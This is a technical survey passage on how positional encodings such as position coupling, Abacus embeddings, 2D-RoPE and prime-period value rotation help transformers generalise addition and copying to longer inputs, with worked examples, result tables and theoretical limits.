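Zhou, Alon and colleagues divide addition into finding the right digits and adding them with the carry. Adding them involves only 200 possible cases, from two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, and all of them occur in short sums. Most of the difficulty with length is therefore in finding the digits, which hints make easier. A model that adds 100-digit numbers with hints has learned to follow labels and handle carries over long inputs, but may still be unable to line up two unlabelled numbers.

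Copying consists almost entirely of finding the right symbol. Copying a string of a's and b's with index hints is therefore close to copying distinct tokens, and a model's success at it is weak evidence that the model could copy the same string without hints. Comparisons of positional encodings should report results with and without hints separately, for addition as well as copying.

The difference may not matter to someone who only needs correct answers. A short program can pad the numbers and insert the hints, then remove the hints and reverse the answer afterwards. The program doesn't do any of the addition, but it must identify exactly where each number begins and which digits correspond. This is easy for sums and much harder for ordinary text, where corresponding tokens have no fixed pattern.

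The model could not easily insert the hints itself. To turn 653 into `a0b6c5d3`, it would have to copy the digits in order and put a label before each one. For a long number with many repeated digits, this is the original copying problem, without labels to help.

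## Giving corresponding tokens the same position

Position coupling marks corresponding tokens without adding anything to the text. Cho and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2024, give all the digits in one column of a sum the same position ID.

### Assigning the IDs

The method builds on learned APE. A program assigns the IDs in four steps:

1. Divide the input into groups of consecutive tokens, so that the tokens of one group correspond to those of another. In addition, the groups are the first number with the plus sign, the second number, and the equals sign with the answer.
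2. Number the tokens in each group consecutively, giving corresponding tokens the same ID.
3. Start from a random ID in each training example, so that every vector up to a preset maximum gets some training. In testing, start from a fixed ID.
4. Give the start marker, the end marker and any filler tokens the ID 0.

For 653 + 49 = 702, with zero-padding, a reversed answer and a starting ID of 6, the result is

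```
token:  6  5  3  +  0  4  9  =  2  0  7  0
ID:     6  7  8  9  6  7  8  9  8  7  6  5
```

The units digits 3, 9 and 2 share the ID 8, the tens digits share 7 and the hundreds digits share 6. The plus and equals signs get 9 only because they are next to a units digit, and the answer's leading zero gets 5 because it follows a digit with the ID 6.

With these IDs, the offset no longer depends on the length of the numbers. The model predicts each answer digit from the preceding token, and the two digits it must add have an ID one lower than that token's. For example, the equals sign has ID 9, so the model needs the digits with ID 8 to predict the first answer digit. The carry comes from the column it has just finished, whose digits have the same ID as the preceding token. The model therefore needs only ID differences of 1 and 0, whether the numbers have 3 digits or 300.

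For copying and reversal, each source token shares an ID with its copy. The equals sign belongs to the answer's group, so its ID has to continue the answer's numbering:

```
copying:   a  b  a  b  =  a  b  a  b
ID:        6  7  8  9  5  6  7  8  9

reversal:  a  b  a  b  =  b  a  b  a
ID:        6  7  8  9 10  9  8  7  6
```

The model copies by finding the source token whose ID is one higher than that of the last token, and reverses by finding the one whose ID is one lower. Repeated letters cause no ambiguity because the lookup uses IDs, not letters. After the last letter, no source token has the next ID, which can signal the model to stop.

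### What trained models reach

Cho and colleagues trained one-layer models with four heads on addition and counted a length as reached if the median exact-match accuracy over eight runs was above 95%:

| Training length | Length reached | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 70 digits | 7.0 |
| 20 digits | 135 digits | 6.75 |
| 30 digits | 200 digits | 6.7 |
| 40 digits | 200 digits | 5.0 |

The last two rows are lower bounds, because the position IDs in this experiment did not allow longer sums. However, the figures are somewhat optimistic, because each run's stopping point was chosen to minimise loss on 200-digit sums, which is impossible without long examples.

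The gain must come from sharing the IDs, since random-start APE also trains every position vector but did poorly on the same task. Coupling also generalised to much greater lengths than index hints did, probably because the token and its ID are already combined in one vector and the program supplies the ID of every answer token.

Models with two to five layers did about as well as those with one. The median for six layers was slightly worse, although the best six-layer run was nearly perfect at 200 digits. Cho and colleagues suspect that deeper models more easily learn shortcuts that fit only the training lengths. This is consistent with the data format results in the previous section, where extra layers helped only with the more complicated formats.

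One-layer models with a training length of 40 copied and reversed strings of digits almost perfectly at every tested length up to 300, far beyond the NoPE and random-start APE models described earlier. Wen and colleagues proved that one layer with a standard relative encoding cannot copy all short binary strings, but their proof concerns a layer that has to use real distances, which change with the length of the string. Here the program has already removed those distances, so the results don't contradict the proof.

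The method also works on tasks with a looser correspondence. When multiplying a long number by a two-digit one, each digit of the answer depends on several digits of the long number, so the tokens do not match one to one. A one-layer model could not learn even the training examples, but models with two or more layers generalised from 40 digits to about 90. In another task, the model received a Minesweeper board and had to write the number of neighbouring mines in each empty cell. Each cell had one ID for its row and one for its column. After training on boards 5 to 9 cells wide, the model was over 98% accurate up to a width of 12 and close to 90% at 14.

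### How one layer can add

Cho and colleagues also constructed a one-layer, two-head transformer by hand that adds correctly using coupled IDs. Each ID k has a vector v_k that represents k − 1 in binary, using P entries of +1 or −1. The dot product of v_k with itself is P, and with any other ID's vector it is at most P − 2, so a head can distinguish the right ID from all others. A token with the ID p carries both v_p and v_(p+1).

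The first head compares v_p in the query with the second vector in each key, so it matches the tokens whose ID is one lower, which are the two digits of the next column. The start marker always matches equally well, so each of the three tokens gets a third of the weight. A digit token's value is three times the digit, and the start marker's value is 0, so the head outputs the sum of the two digits.

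The second head compares v_p with v_p and finds the tokens with the same ID. These are the digits a and b of the column just finished and the answer digit c below them. If r is the carry into that column and u the carry out of it, then

```
a + b + r = c + 10u,   so   a + b − c = 10u − r
```

The difference is 9 or 10 if the column produces a carry, and 0 or −1 if it does not. The feed-forward network can read the carry from this number and add it to the first head's sum. On the worked example, the steps are:

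| Last token (ID) | Digits found by head 1 | Their sum | Digits found by head 2 | a + b − c | Carry | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| = (9) | 3 and 9 | 12 | none | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 (8) | 5 and 4 | 9 | 3, 9 and 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 (7) | 6 and 0 | 6 | 5, 4 and 0 | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| 7 (6) | none | 0 | 6, 0 and 7 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (5) | none | – | only itself | – | – | end marker |

The last row also shows how the model stops. The final answer digit is the only token with its ID, so the second head splits its weight between that digit and the start marker. The start marker gets half the weight, compared with a quarter at the other answer digits and a third at the equals sign. The feed-forward network uses this difference to produce the end marker.

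If the token vectors have d entries, the construction can add numbers of up to

```
2^⌊(d − 17)/2⌋ − 2   digits
```

With 37 entries, that is 1,022 digits. However, the heads' attention must still not spread over a long input. To prevent this, the proof multiplies the attention scores by a factor M, which must be at least ½ ln(N − 1) + 3 for an input of N tokens. A factor of 6 is enough for 133-digit sums and 7 for 992-digit sums, so the weights need to grow only slowly with input length.

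Training produced something very similar. Cho and colleagues trained a one-layer, two-head model on sums of up to five digits and averaged its attention over 10,000 six-digit sums. One head attended to the two digits of the next column, and the other to the three digits that determine the carry. This is good evidence that the model uses the coupled IDs as intended, although the test sums were only one digit longer than the longest training sums.

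### Abacus embeddings

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, arrived at nearly the same method independently. They write all numbers with the units digit first, without padding, and count from the start of each number. All other tokens get the ID 0. The sum 653 + 49 = 702 becomes

```
token:  3  5  6  +  9  4  =  2  0  7
ID:     1  2  3  0  1  2  0  1  2  3
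```

These Abacus embeddings require less knowledge of the task than position coupling. The program that assigns the IDs has to recognise where each number starts, but it doesn't need information about which numbers the model will combine or how. Models that learned addition and subtraction together used the same IDs. Combining Abacus embeddings with a general-purpose encoding, either FIRE or RoPE, gave better results on addition than using that encoding alone.

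In training, the count starts from a random ID between 1 and k, where k is usually 100. McLeish and colleagues trained 16-layer models for one day on one graphics card, using numbers of up to 20 digits. On longer sums of up to 100 digits, a standard transformer with Abacus embeddings averaged 92.9% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99.1% when the model ran a block of eight layers twice and received the original input again at every layer. Five such models were all at least 95% accurate on 120-digit sums, six times the training length, which is much more consistent than the recipe with index hints and FIRE.

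One of the smaller experiments with Abacus embeddings comes closer to copying. The model receives two strings of 0s of different lengths, the shorter of which also contains a single 1. It has to write a string as long as the longer input, with the 1 in the same place as in the shorter input. Abacus embeddings helped a great deal, but accuracy was lower than on addition, and most of the wrong outputs had one 0 too many or too few. So even when corresponding tokens share a position ID, a model can have trouble ending a long run of identical symbols in the right place.

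Sorting shows that the benefit depends on what the IDs encode. The models trained on lists of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each, and had to return the numbers' labels in ascending order:

| Test | FIRE | Abacus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers of up to 30 digits | 55.3% | 68.6% | 67.3% |
| Lists of up to 30 numbers | 21.4% | 9.7% | 21.1% |
| Both longer | 3.7% | 2.7% | 4.5% |

Abacus embeddings encode a digit's position within its number but not the number's position in the list. They improved accuracy on longer numbers but did worse than FIRE on longer lists.

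### Numbers of fixed width

The layout of the input can also align corresponding tokens. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) pads the front of shorter numbers so that every number has a fixed width. Digits in the same column are then always the same distance apart, which suits a relative encoding. The models had no causal mask and filled in the whole answer at once.

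After training on numbers of up to 5 digits, a model with APE failed at 6 digits. A model with a relative encoding kept working on much longer numbers, though its accuracy declined gradually and then dropped abruptly at 50 digits. At that length the numbers filled their fields, leaving none of the padding that had always separated them in training. Accuracy also fluctuated during training, and a small set of longer sums was used to decide when to stop.

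To test whether a model could instead learn the alignment from suitable examples, the study added the same number of zeros to the end of both numbers, so that 12 + 34 would also appear as 1200 + 3400. The APE model got more than 99.9% of such shifted sums right but still failed on ordinary 10-digit sums, mostly in the units digit. The shifted examples included non-zero digits in both high and low places, but no single example had them more than five places apart. The examples therefore didn't require the model to learn that distant high digits don't affect the units.

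A proof explains these results for a much simpler learner. It has a single layer of attention without softmax, its scores depend only on position, and each output should be a weighted sum of a token and its two neighbours:

```
y_i = α (θ · x_i) + β (θ · x_(i−1)) + β (θ · x_(i+1))
```

In training, all inputs beyond a certain position are zero. The APE vectors of the unused positions shrink to zero even with unlimited data of this kind. With shifted examples, which the proof covers only for β = 0, pairs of distant positions get large scores when they should get zero. A relative encoding learns non-zero scores at exactly the three distances that matter, so it works at every position. The proof shows that this learner needs the structure built in, but not that every transformer does or that addition requires it.

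### More numbers and longer multipliers

Sharing IDs between columns is not enough to add a varying number of numbers. Each answer digit then depends on one digit from every number, so the model has to combine more tokens as the list grows. In a follow-up, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, have the model write running totals and give each token two IDs, one for its column and one for its number. For 57 + 48 + 96 = 201, with the totals reversed, these are

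```
token:   0 5 7 + 0 4 8 + 0 9 6 = 0 0 0 > 7 5 0 > 5 0 1 > 1 0 2
column:  4 3 2 1 4 3 2 1 4 3 2 1 2 3 4 1 2 3 4 1 2 3 4 1 2 3 4
number:  1 1 1 1 2 2 2 2 3 3 3 1 1 1 1 2 2 2 2 3 3 3 3 4 4 4 4
```

The model calculates the total 105, which has the number ID 3, by adding the two numbers with the ID 2, which are 48 and the previous total of 57. It now adds two numbers at every step, however many numbers the question contains.

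The training data had up to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits. Two-layer models with two heads per layer reached a median exact-match accuracy of at least 90% on every combination up to 30 numbers of 30 digits. The longest of these answers has 1,023 tokens, so 90% corresponds to about 99.99% per token if errors are independent. Both coupled positions and running totals were necessary. Coupled models without running totals failed outside the training range, and models that used running totals with NoPE or FIRE failed completely at 13 numbers of 13 digits.

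Multiplying two long numbers requires three IDs per token and two stages of working. The model first writes the product of the first number with each digit of the second, then the running totals. After training on numbers of up to 10 digits, models multiplied 20-digit by 15-digit numbers with a median accuracy of at least 78%. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that designing the working and the IDs still relies heavily on intuition.

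### Letting the model predict the IDs

In all these tasks, the program can assign the ID of every answer token before the model writes it. This is impossible when the next relevant place depends on the content. Suppose a model must start from a given variable and follow a chain of assignments, such as x ← y, through a list. Each step can lead anywhere in the list, so a program that supplied the right ID would be doing part of the task.

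In *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) have the model predict both the next token and its coupled position ID at each step, then feed both back in. They call this predictive position coupling. On chains of 2 to 5 assignments, the model generalised well to inputs three times the training length. An answer counted as correct only if every token and ID was right. Removing the coupling or the written steps considerably reduced accuracy on longer inputs.

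A person still designs the position IDs that couple corresponding tokens in the training examples, and the model learns to continue these IDs on new inputs.

Golowich and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why coupling helps. They study an idealised attention layer that scores small sets of tokens together. They prove that it generalises to longer inputs if each prediction depends on a fixed number of relevant tokens that lie within a fixed distance of one another, given some further assumptions about the data. Copying needs only one source token per step, but that token is further away in longer strings. Coupling restores the distance condition because it keeps the relevant tokens' position IDs close even when the tokens are far apart in the text.

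### A person supplies the alignment

The main objection to position coupling, as to index hints, is that it does the hardest part of the task for the model. In copying, the program only has to restart the numbering at the equals sign, but this removes the growing offset that the model would otherwise have to work out. The model then only has to look for the next ID and return the token there. Success at length 300 is therefore little evidence that the same transformer could find the alignment by itself.

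As with hints, this matters less to someone who only needs correct sums. With Abacus embeddings, the program that assigns the IDs is simple enough to apply to numbers within ordinary text, although McLeish and colleagues did not test their models on natural language. No such program exists for general copying, because a quotation can begin anywhere in a document, and before the model has written it, nothing marks which passage it will come from.

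### The preset maximum ID

Learned vectors exist only up to the highest ID in training, so someone has to choose the longest possible input in advance. Several of the best results stop exactly at that limit:

| Task and method | Training length | Highest ID | Longest input that fits | Longest successful test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, position coupling | 30 | 202 | 200 | 200 |
| Copying, position coupling | 40 | 301 | 300 | 300 |
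| Addition, Abacus | 20 | 121 | 120 | 120 |
| Addition, position coupling | 160 | 1,003 | 1,001 | 500 |

In the first three rows, the maximum the experimenters chose determined the length reached, so the figures do not show at what length the learned procedure would fail. Lowering k in the Abacus experiments reduced the length reached accordingly.

Raising the maximum spreads the same amount of training over more vectors, and the highest IDs get the least. With 20-digit numbers and k = 100, 20 different starting points produce a number that includes the ID 50, but only one produces a number that includes the ID 119. McLeish and colleagues found that models did poorly on the highest IDs when k was larger, and they expect longer training to fix this. In the last row of the table, Cho and colleagues needed a training length of 160 to reach 500 digits, as 40 and 80 were not enough.

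RoPE has no table of vectors to limit the number of positions, so Cho and colleagues also tried rotating queries and keys by the coupled IDs. During training they multiplied the rotation angles by a random whole number from 1 to 5, to expose the model to larger angles than short sums produce. Twelve-layer models trained on up to 40 digits then generalised to about 100, half the length that one-layer models reached with learned vectors. Ordinary RoPE failed immediately beyond 40.

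## Encodings that align a string with its copy

Position coupling needs a task-specific program to number every token of the answer. Two encodings from 2026 are meant to produce a similar alignment with one fixed rule for all text. 2D-RoPE, from Wen and colleagues, gives each token a row and a column, so a string and its copy can be placed one above the other. Value rotation, from Guo and colleagues, lets a model measure how far each token is from the last marker. Both groups were responding to the failures on repeated strings.

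### Rows and columns

2D-RoPE treats text as a grid in which every line break starts a new row. The first token is at row 0, column 0, and each later token gets its place from the token before it:

```
after an ordinary token:  same row, next column
after a line break:       next row, column 0
```

Each line break is the last token of its row. The encoding works like RoPE, except that half of each head's pairs of entries rotate by row number and the other half by column number, so the attention score depends on how many rows and columns separate two tokens.

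Suppose the prompt has `in :` before the string and `out :` before the copy, with a line break (↵) between them. A string of 5 tokens and a string of 8 tokens look like this:

```
column:  0    1  2  3  4  5  6  7
row 0:   in   :  a  b  a  b  b  ↵
row 1:   out  :  a  b  a  b  b

column:  0    1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9  10
row 0:   in   :  a  b  a  b  b  a  b  a  ↵
row 1:   out  :  a  b  a  b  b  a  b  a
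```

| Letter to write | Last token so far (row 1) | Source token (row 0) | Column difference | Ordinary offset, 5 tokens | Ordinary offset, 8 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | column 1 | column 2 | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Third | column 3 | column 4 | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Fifth | column 5 | column 6 | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Eighth | column 8 | column 9 | 1 | – | 10 |

The source token is always one row up and one column to the right, whatever the length of the string. After the last letter, the token in that position is the line break at the end of row 0, which can serve as the stop signal.

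The layout needs at least one token between the line break and the copy. Without that token, the model would have to predict the first letter of the copy from the line break, whose column depends on the length of the string.

With a fixed difference in rows and columns, copying becomes as simple as fetching the previous token, and one layer is enough. Wen and colleagues prove this with a construction in which all tokens have the same query and key, so attention scores depend only on position. It copies every binary string up to length ρ^(d/12), where ρ again measures the size of the weights and d is the number of entries per head. For d = 120 that is ρ^10, compared with roughly ρ² for their two-layer construction with ordinary RoPE.

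A second theorem states that the best possible weights for training strings up to length L, under a limit on the largest weight, also copy much longer strings. However, it assumes that d is above 10,000 and L is above d⁴, which means training strings of more than 10^16 symbols. It also does not show that training would find those weights. The evidence for 2D-RoPE is therefore mainly experimental.

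### From 100 symbols to 100,000

Wen and colleagues trained small models from scratch on unbalanced binary strings of 1 to 100 symbols, with eight seeds for each encoding. One-layer models with 2D-RoPE copied perfectly up to about 1,000 times the training length, or 100,000 symbols. Twelve-layer models did so up to about 100 times, or 10,000 symbols, which was still far longer than models with the standard encodings could copy.

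The one-layer result is especially informative, because a single layer cannot form an induction head, so the success must come from the grid.

The gap between 1,000 times and 100 times may be weak evidence about the effect of depth. The one-layer models had room for 260,000 tokens and the twelve-layer models for 26,000. Both the string and its copy had to fit, so the tests could not go much beyond 130,000 and 13,000 symbols. Each run was tested on only ten strings per range of lengths. Even a perfect score on all 80 strings in a range, across the eight runs, is compatible with an average failure rate of almost 4%.

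### 2D-RoPE in language models

Wen and colleagues also pretrained language models with 350 million to 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text, in contexts of about 2,000 tokens. They changed only the positional encoding. They then fine-tuned each model on 200,000 unbalanced binary strings of up to about 1,000 symbols. These are the percentages of such strings that the models copied correctly:

| Parameters (pretraining tokens) | Encoding | 1K symbols | 2K | 4K | 8K |
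|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million (7 billion) | RoPE | 97.2 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 350 million (7 billion) | 2D-RoPE | 97.4 | 69.2 | 33.4 | 2.4 |
| 730 million (15 billion) | RoPE | 97.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 730 million (15 billion) | 2D-RoPE | 99.4 | 74.6 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| 730 million (100 billion) | RoPE | 99.6 | 29.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 730 million (100 billion) | 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 96.3 | 72.8 | 15.8 |
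| 1.4 billion (28 billion) | RoPE | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.4 billion (28 billion) | 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 |

2D-RoPE is clearly better beyond the training length, but the gain is far smaller than in the models trained only to copy. The best model copies every string correctly at twice the training length and 62% of strings at eight times. The gain may be smaller because pretraining on text gives a model strong induction heads, which fine-tuning has to override.

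Doubling the learning rate (the size of each training step) during fine-tuning raised the largest 2D-RoPE model's copying accuracy at 8K from 61.8% to 99.0%. Its average on eight tests of common sense and general knowledge fell only from 46.8% to 45.9%. With RoPE, no learning rate in the comparison produced any correct copies at 4K.

The paper reports two conflicting sets of results for the recursively built strings, which the models had not seen in fine-tuning. At 8K, the largest 2D-RoPE model reaches 87.3% accuracy in one set and 1.8% in the other, with the same learning rate. 2D-RoPE outperforms RoPE in both sets, but the size of its advantage is unclear.

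Replacing RoPE with 2D-RoPE seems to do little harm to general ability. After fine-tuning, average scores on the eight tests differed by no more than about one percentage point at every model size, and 2D-RoPE scored higher at all but the smallest. In the longest pretraining runs, models with the two encodings also had nearly the same prediction error on text.

Alternating layers of RoPE and 2D-RoPE gave mixed results. At 1.4 billion parameters, the hybrid copied 73.6% of 2K strings, a rate between those of the two pure models. At 730 million parameters and 15 billion tokens, it did no better than RoPE.

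The 350-million-parameter model also learned to turn comma-separated measurements into Python lists. The opening bracket shifts the copy by the same amount at every length. After fine-tuning on lists of 50 to 150 values, the 2D-RoPE model made no errors on lists up to three times as long, while the RoPE model improved little beyond the training range.

Wen and colleagues report that 2D-RoPE also beat the commercial models on this task, but those models were prompted without fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B, a larger open model with RoPE, is a fairer comparison because it was fine-tuned on the same binary strings, and it still failed at some copying.

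### Doing without line breaks

The grid depends on line breaks to put the string and its copy in separate rows. When Wen and colleagues replaced the line break between them with an asterisk, everything fell into one row. 2D-RoPE then worked almost like ordinary RoPE and lost most of its advantage on longer strings.

Even with line breaks, the fixed difference depends on the layout. If a source has m lines, each line's copy is m rows below it, so the offset grows with the number of lines, just as it used to grow with the number of tokens. When a quotation starts in the middle of a paragraph, the column difference is constant throughout the quotation but depends on where the quotation began, so the model has to infer that difference each time. The experiments used strings that fit on one line and began at a fixed column.

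Auto-2D-RoPE is a variant in which the model learns where rows begin. In each layer, a small learned function reads the vector of the current token and produces two numbers, u and v, between 0 and 1. They determine the place of the next token:

```
next column = u × column + v
next row    = row + (1 − u)
```

When u and v are both close to 1, the next token is one column further along in the same row. When both are close to 0, the next token starts a new row at about column 0. A model that produces values close to 0 at each asterisk and close to 1 everywhere else has rebuilt the grid, with asterisks as line breaks. Intermediate values give fractional rows and columns.

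In the asterisk test, Auto-2D-RoPE still generalised to longer strings. One weakness is that u must be extremely close to 1 in a long row. If u is 0.999 and v is 1, the column number can never exceed 1,000, and by the thousandth token neighbouring columns are only 0.37 apart. Wen and colleagues leave open how to scale the method to practical language models.

### Measuring the distance from a marker

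In ordinary attention, position affects only the weights, so a head that gives all its weight to the start marker returns the same vector at position 10 as at position 400. Value rotation makes the returned vector depend on distance. The head rotates each value backwards according to its own position, takes the weighted sum, and rotates the result forwards according to the position that is attending:

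```
output(t) = R(tθ) × [ sum of weight(t, i) × R(−iθ) v_i over all i ≤ t ]
```

If all the weight is on a marker at position m, the output is R((t − m)θ) v_m, which is the marker's value rotated by an angle proportional to the distance from the marker.

Guo and colleagues set θ to 360° divided by a prime number q. The output then has q possible positions, like a clock hand, and its position gives the distance modulo q, the remainder when the distance is divided by q.

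With q = 5, the encoding rotates by 72° per token. A distance of 7 tokens gives one full turn plus 144°, the same angle as a distance of 2. A second head with q = 7 can separate the two distances, because they leave remainders of 0 and 2 when divided by 7.

| Distance | Remainder modulo 5 | Remainder modulo 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 34 | 4 | 6 |
| 35 | 0 | 0 |
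| 37 | 2 | 2 |

Two distances share both remainders only if their difference is divisible by 5 and by 7, and so by 35. The two remainders together therefore identify every distance from 0 to 34. This is an instance of the Chinese remainder theorem. If no two periods have a common factor, the remainders identify every number below the product of the periods. For periods of 5, 7, 11 and 13, the product is 5,005.

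The string in this format has a start marker before it, and an end-of-input marker and a copy marker after it. Copying then takes two layers:

1. In the first layer, each source token attends to the start marker and each copied token attends to the copy marker. The same letter therefore gets the same remainders in the string and in its copy.
2. In the second layer, the model takes the remainders at the last token, moves each one forward by one, and looks for the source token that has the result.

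The second layer's score for a source token is highest when all remainders match. If the token's distance differs from the required one by x, the score before scaling is

```
sum over all periods q of  [ cos(360° × x / q) − 1 ]
```

Suppose the string is ten a's and the periods are 5 and 7. After the model has copied seven letters, the last token has remainders 2 and 0, so the next letter to copy has remainders 3 and 1, which belong to the eighth letter. That letter scores 0. The seventh and ninth letters score −1.07, and the third letter, which matches modulo 5 but not modulo 7, scores −1.22. A large scaling factor then gives nearly all the weight to the eighth letter.

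After ten letters, the required remainders are 1 and 4, which correspond to distance 11. The end-of-input marker is at that distance, so the model writes its end marker. The model uses the same lookup to copy and to stop, without comparing letters.

Small periods also keep the readings easy to distinguish. With a period of 13, neighbouring readings are about 28° apart however long the string is, unlike the labels in the two-layer RoPE construction. Guo and colleagues prove that two layers with value rotation can copy every string up to any sufficiently large chosen length and stop correctly, with few heads and low numerical precision. The eight primes from 2 to 19 already have a product of about 9.7 million.

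### The collapse just past 5,005

The trained models had two layers. The four heads of the first layer used the periods 5, 7, 11 and 13, and the second layer had no positional encoding. The models were trained on the same mixture of random, block and single-letter strings as the six-layer models with standard encodings, at lengths from 1 to 2,000. The periods were fixed, but the models learned everything else, including which marker to attend to. The loss stayed flat for about 40,000 updates and then dropped sharply.

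All three seeds copied every test string correctly up to length 2,000, including the single-letter strings on which every standard encoding did badly. The averages beyond that were:

| Test length | Random letters | Blocks of about 101 letters | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,008 to 5,000 | 98.0% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 5,008 | 0.35% | 25.0% | 55.6% |

Average accuracy is high up to length 5,000, but in two of the three runs, accuracy on random strings fell below 50% at some length in that range. The learned lookup is therefore less exact than the one in the proof, although it works most of the time.

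The remainders repeat after position 5,005. In a string of 5,008 letters, the first letter has the same four remainders as letter 5,006, so the remainders do not determine which of the two the model should write. The second and third letters have the same problem, and the fourth shares its remainders with the end-of-input marker. Under exact-match scoring, these few ambiguous positions are enough to make the model fail on almost every random string.

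When all the letters in a string are the same, the model can confuse one with another and still copy correctly, but if it confuses a letter with the marker, it can stop in the wrong place. This may explain why the three runs' results on single-letter strings of length 5,008 varied so much (73%, 91% and 3%).

Nothing in the training data suggests a failure at 5,005, which is 2.5 times the training length. Only the choice of periods predicts one, so the collapse is strong evidence that the models use the remainders. The test lengths increased in steps of eight, so the exact length at which accuracy collapsed is unknown, but the proof guarantees distinct remainders only up to 5,003 letters.

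Training on short strings also covers more of this encoding than of most others. Every remainder for every period occurs within the first 13 tokens after a marker, and longer strings only add new combinations. A fifth head with period 17 would raise the product of the periods to 85,085. The experiments included only one set of periods, so they did not test whether a model trained up to length 2,000 could use that whole range.

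### Value rotation in language models

No language model has yet used prime periods, but some use the same rotation with other angles. García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026), in *RoVE*, rotated values at RoPE's usual speeds and kept ordinary RoPE in the attention scores. They trained models with 124 and 354 million parameters on ordinary text in contexts of 1,024 tokens. These are the perplexities of the larger models:

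| Encoding | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 15.6 | 293 | 840 | 1,413 |
| RoPE with rotated values | 15.5 | 134 | 311 | 458 |
| RoPE with YaRN | 15.6 | 16.1 | 48.6 | 155 |
| RoPE with rotated values and YaRN | 15.5 | 15.8 | 18.4 | 36.0 |

Rotating the values helped at every length, but without YaRN, perplexity still rose steeply as soon as the text exceeded the training length. The models also improved at retrieving information from long texts, but García-Castellanos and colleagues did not test exact copying.

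They point out that DeepSeek-V4 already performs the same operation for a different reason. Its keys and values share stored vectors, so rotating the keys also rotates the values, and rotating the output back keeps the positions relative. DeepSeek V4 Pro was still among the commercial models that had trouble copying repeated strings. Value rotation at ordinary speeds therefore does not seem to be enough for reliable copying, although the model's compressed attention could also have caused the trouble.

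### What each encoding needs

| | 2D-RoPE | Value rotation with prime periods |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied by design | a line break between string and copy, and a fixed layout around them | markers before the string and before the copy, and a set of periods |
| Left to training | which row and column to attend to | which marker to attend to, and how to match the remainders |
| Limit set by the IDs or periods | none fixed in advance | just below the product of the periods |
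| Symbols in the main copying tests | 2 | 26 |
| Longest successful test in small models | about 100,000 symbols, 1,000 times the training length | 5,000 letters, 2.5 times the training length |
| Tests in language models | copying, after fine-tuning, at up to 1.4 billion parameters | none |

Both encodings need less information than position coupling, because no program has to number the answer for each task. But both rely on a prompt that marks where the string and the copy begin. A benchmark or data-processing tool can guarantee this format, while an ordinary conversation usually cannot.

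The alignment also works only when the copy keeps the original order. To reverse a string of n letters, a model that has written k of them has to shift by n − 2k columns in 2D-RoPE, or by n − 2k places in value rotation, so the shift changes with the length of the string and at every step. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues tested reversal or addition, so their results support these encodings only for copying in the original order.

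For someone who controls the prompt format, 2D-RoPE currently has stronger evidence, since it has worked in pretrained models and on a task other than binary strings. Value rotation has passed a harder test of stopping, because its models copied thousands of identical letters and stopped in the right place. The 2D-RoPE tests had no separate category for strings of a single repeated letter.

The main open question for value rotation is how it would affect a general language model. In ordinary text, attention heads need to pass on what a word means, and rotating the values changes that information depending on distance. The results with RoPE's usual rotation speeds suggest that models can still work despite this, but Guo and colleagues have not yet tested prime periods on ordinary text or combined them with RoPE.

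## Telling a general rule from a wider range of lengths

A model that copies strings ten times longer than any in its training data has learned more than a list of those strings. What it has learned could still be any of three things:

- an unlimited rule, which is right at every length;
- a limit-bound rule, which is right up to a limit set by the encoding or the numerical precision, whatever the training length;
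- a practised range, which is right at the lengths in the training data and for some distance beyond them.

The longest length a model can copy reliably depends on its design if it has learned a general rule that works up to some limit, and on its training data if it has only learned to copy the range of lengths it practised. Which of these applies can also differ between random and repeated strings.

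### Why copying always has a limit

No transformer with fixed weights and fixed precision can copy every string of every length, even though it keeps all its earlier tokens and so its memory grows with the input. The earlier argument, in which Alice holds the source and Bob has to write the copy, shows why. If each query has d entries of p bits, there are at most 2^(pd) different queries, however long the string is. For each of them, Alice can work out in advance what every attention head would collect from her tokens, and send Bob the results. Rounding gives each result a fixed number of bits, so her message has the same size for every string. Bob can then run the rest of the model and write out the copy. If the source has more binary symbols than the message has bits, the copy must be wrong for some strings.

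This version of the argument covers encodings such as RoPE and sinusoidal APE, in which position acts only through the queries and keys. Its limit is far too high to matter in practice, since 64 entries of 16 bits already allow 2^1024 different queries. Other limits apply at much shorter lengths, when position IDs run out or repeat, or when rounding affects long runs of one letter.

Guo and colleagues therefore define success at copying relative to a "design horizon" N. One set of weights has to copy every string up to length N and stop correctly, which makes this a limit-bound rule in the terms used here. The model may be wider, deeper or more precise for a larger N, but its weights may not depend on the length of the string it is copying.

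Rules that work at any length do exist for easier tasks, such as checking whether an "a" has occurred anywhere in the input. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues also find the unlimited case useful for predicting how well a transformer will generalise over limited lengths. They expect it to generalise poorly even over a modest range if the task would require different weights for each length.

### What each possibility predicts

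| Test | Unlimited rule | Limit-bound rule | Practised range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths just below and above the limit | no change | accurate below, failing above | already failing below |
| Higher limit, same training lengths | no change | reach rises with the limit | reach hardly changes |
| Longer training strings, same limit | accurate at every tested length | reach stays at the limit | reach grows with the training length |
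| Repeated strings instead of random ones | no change | no change below the limit | may fail, even at trained lengths |
| Same strings, shifted position IDs | no change | no change while the IDs stay within the limit | may fail at unpractised IDs |
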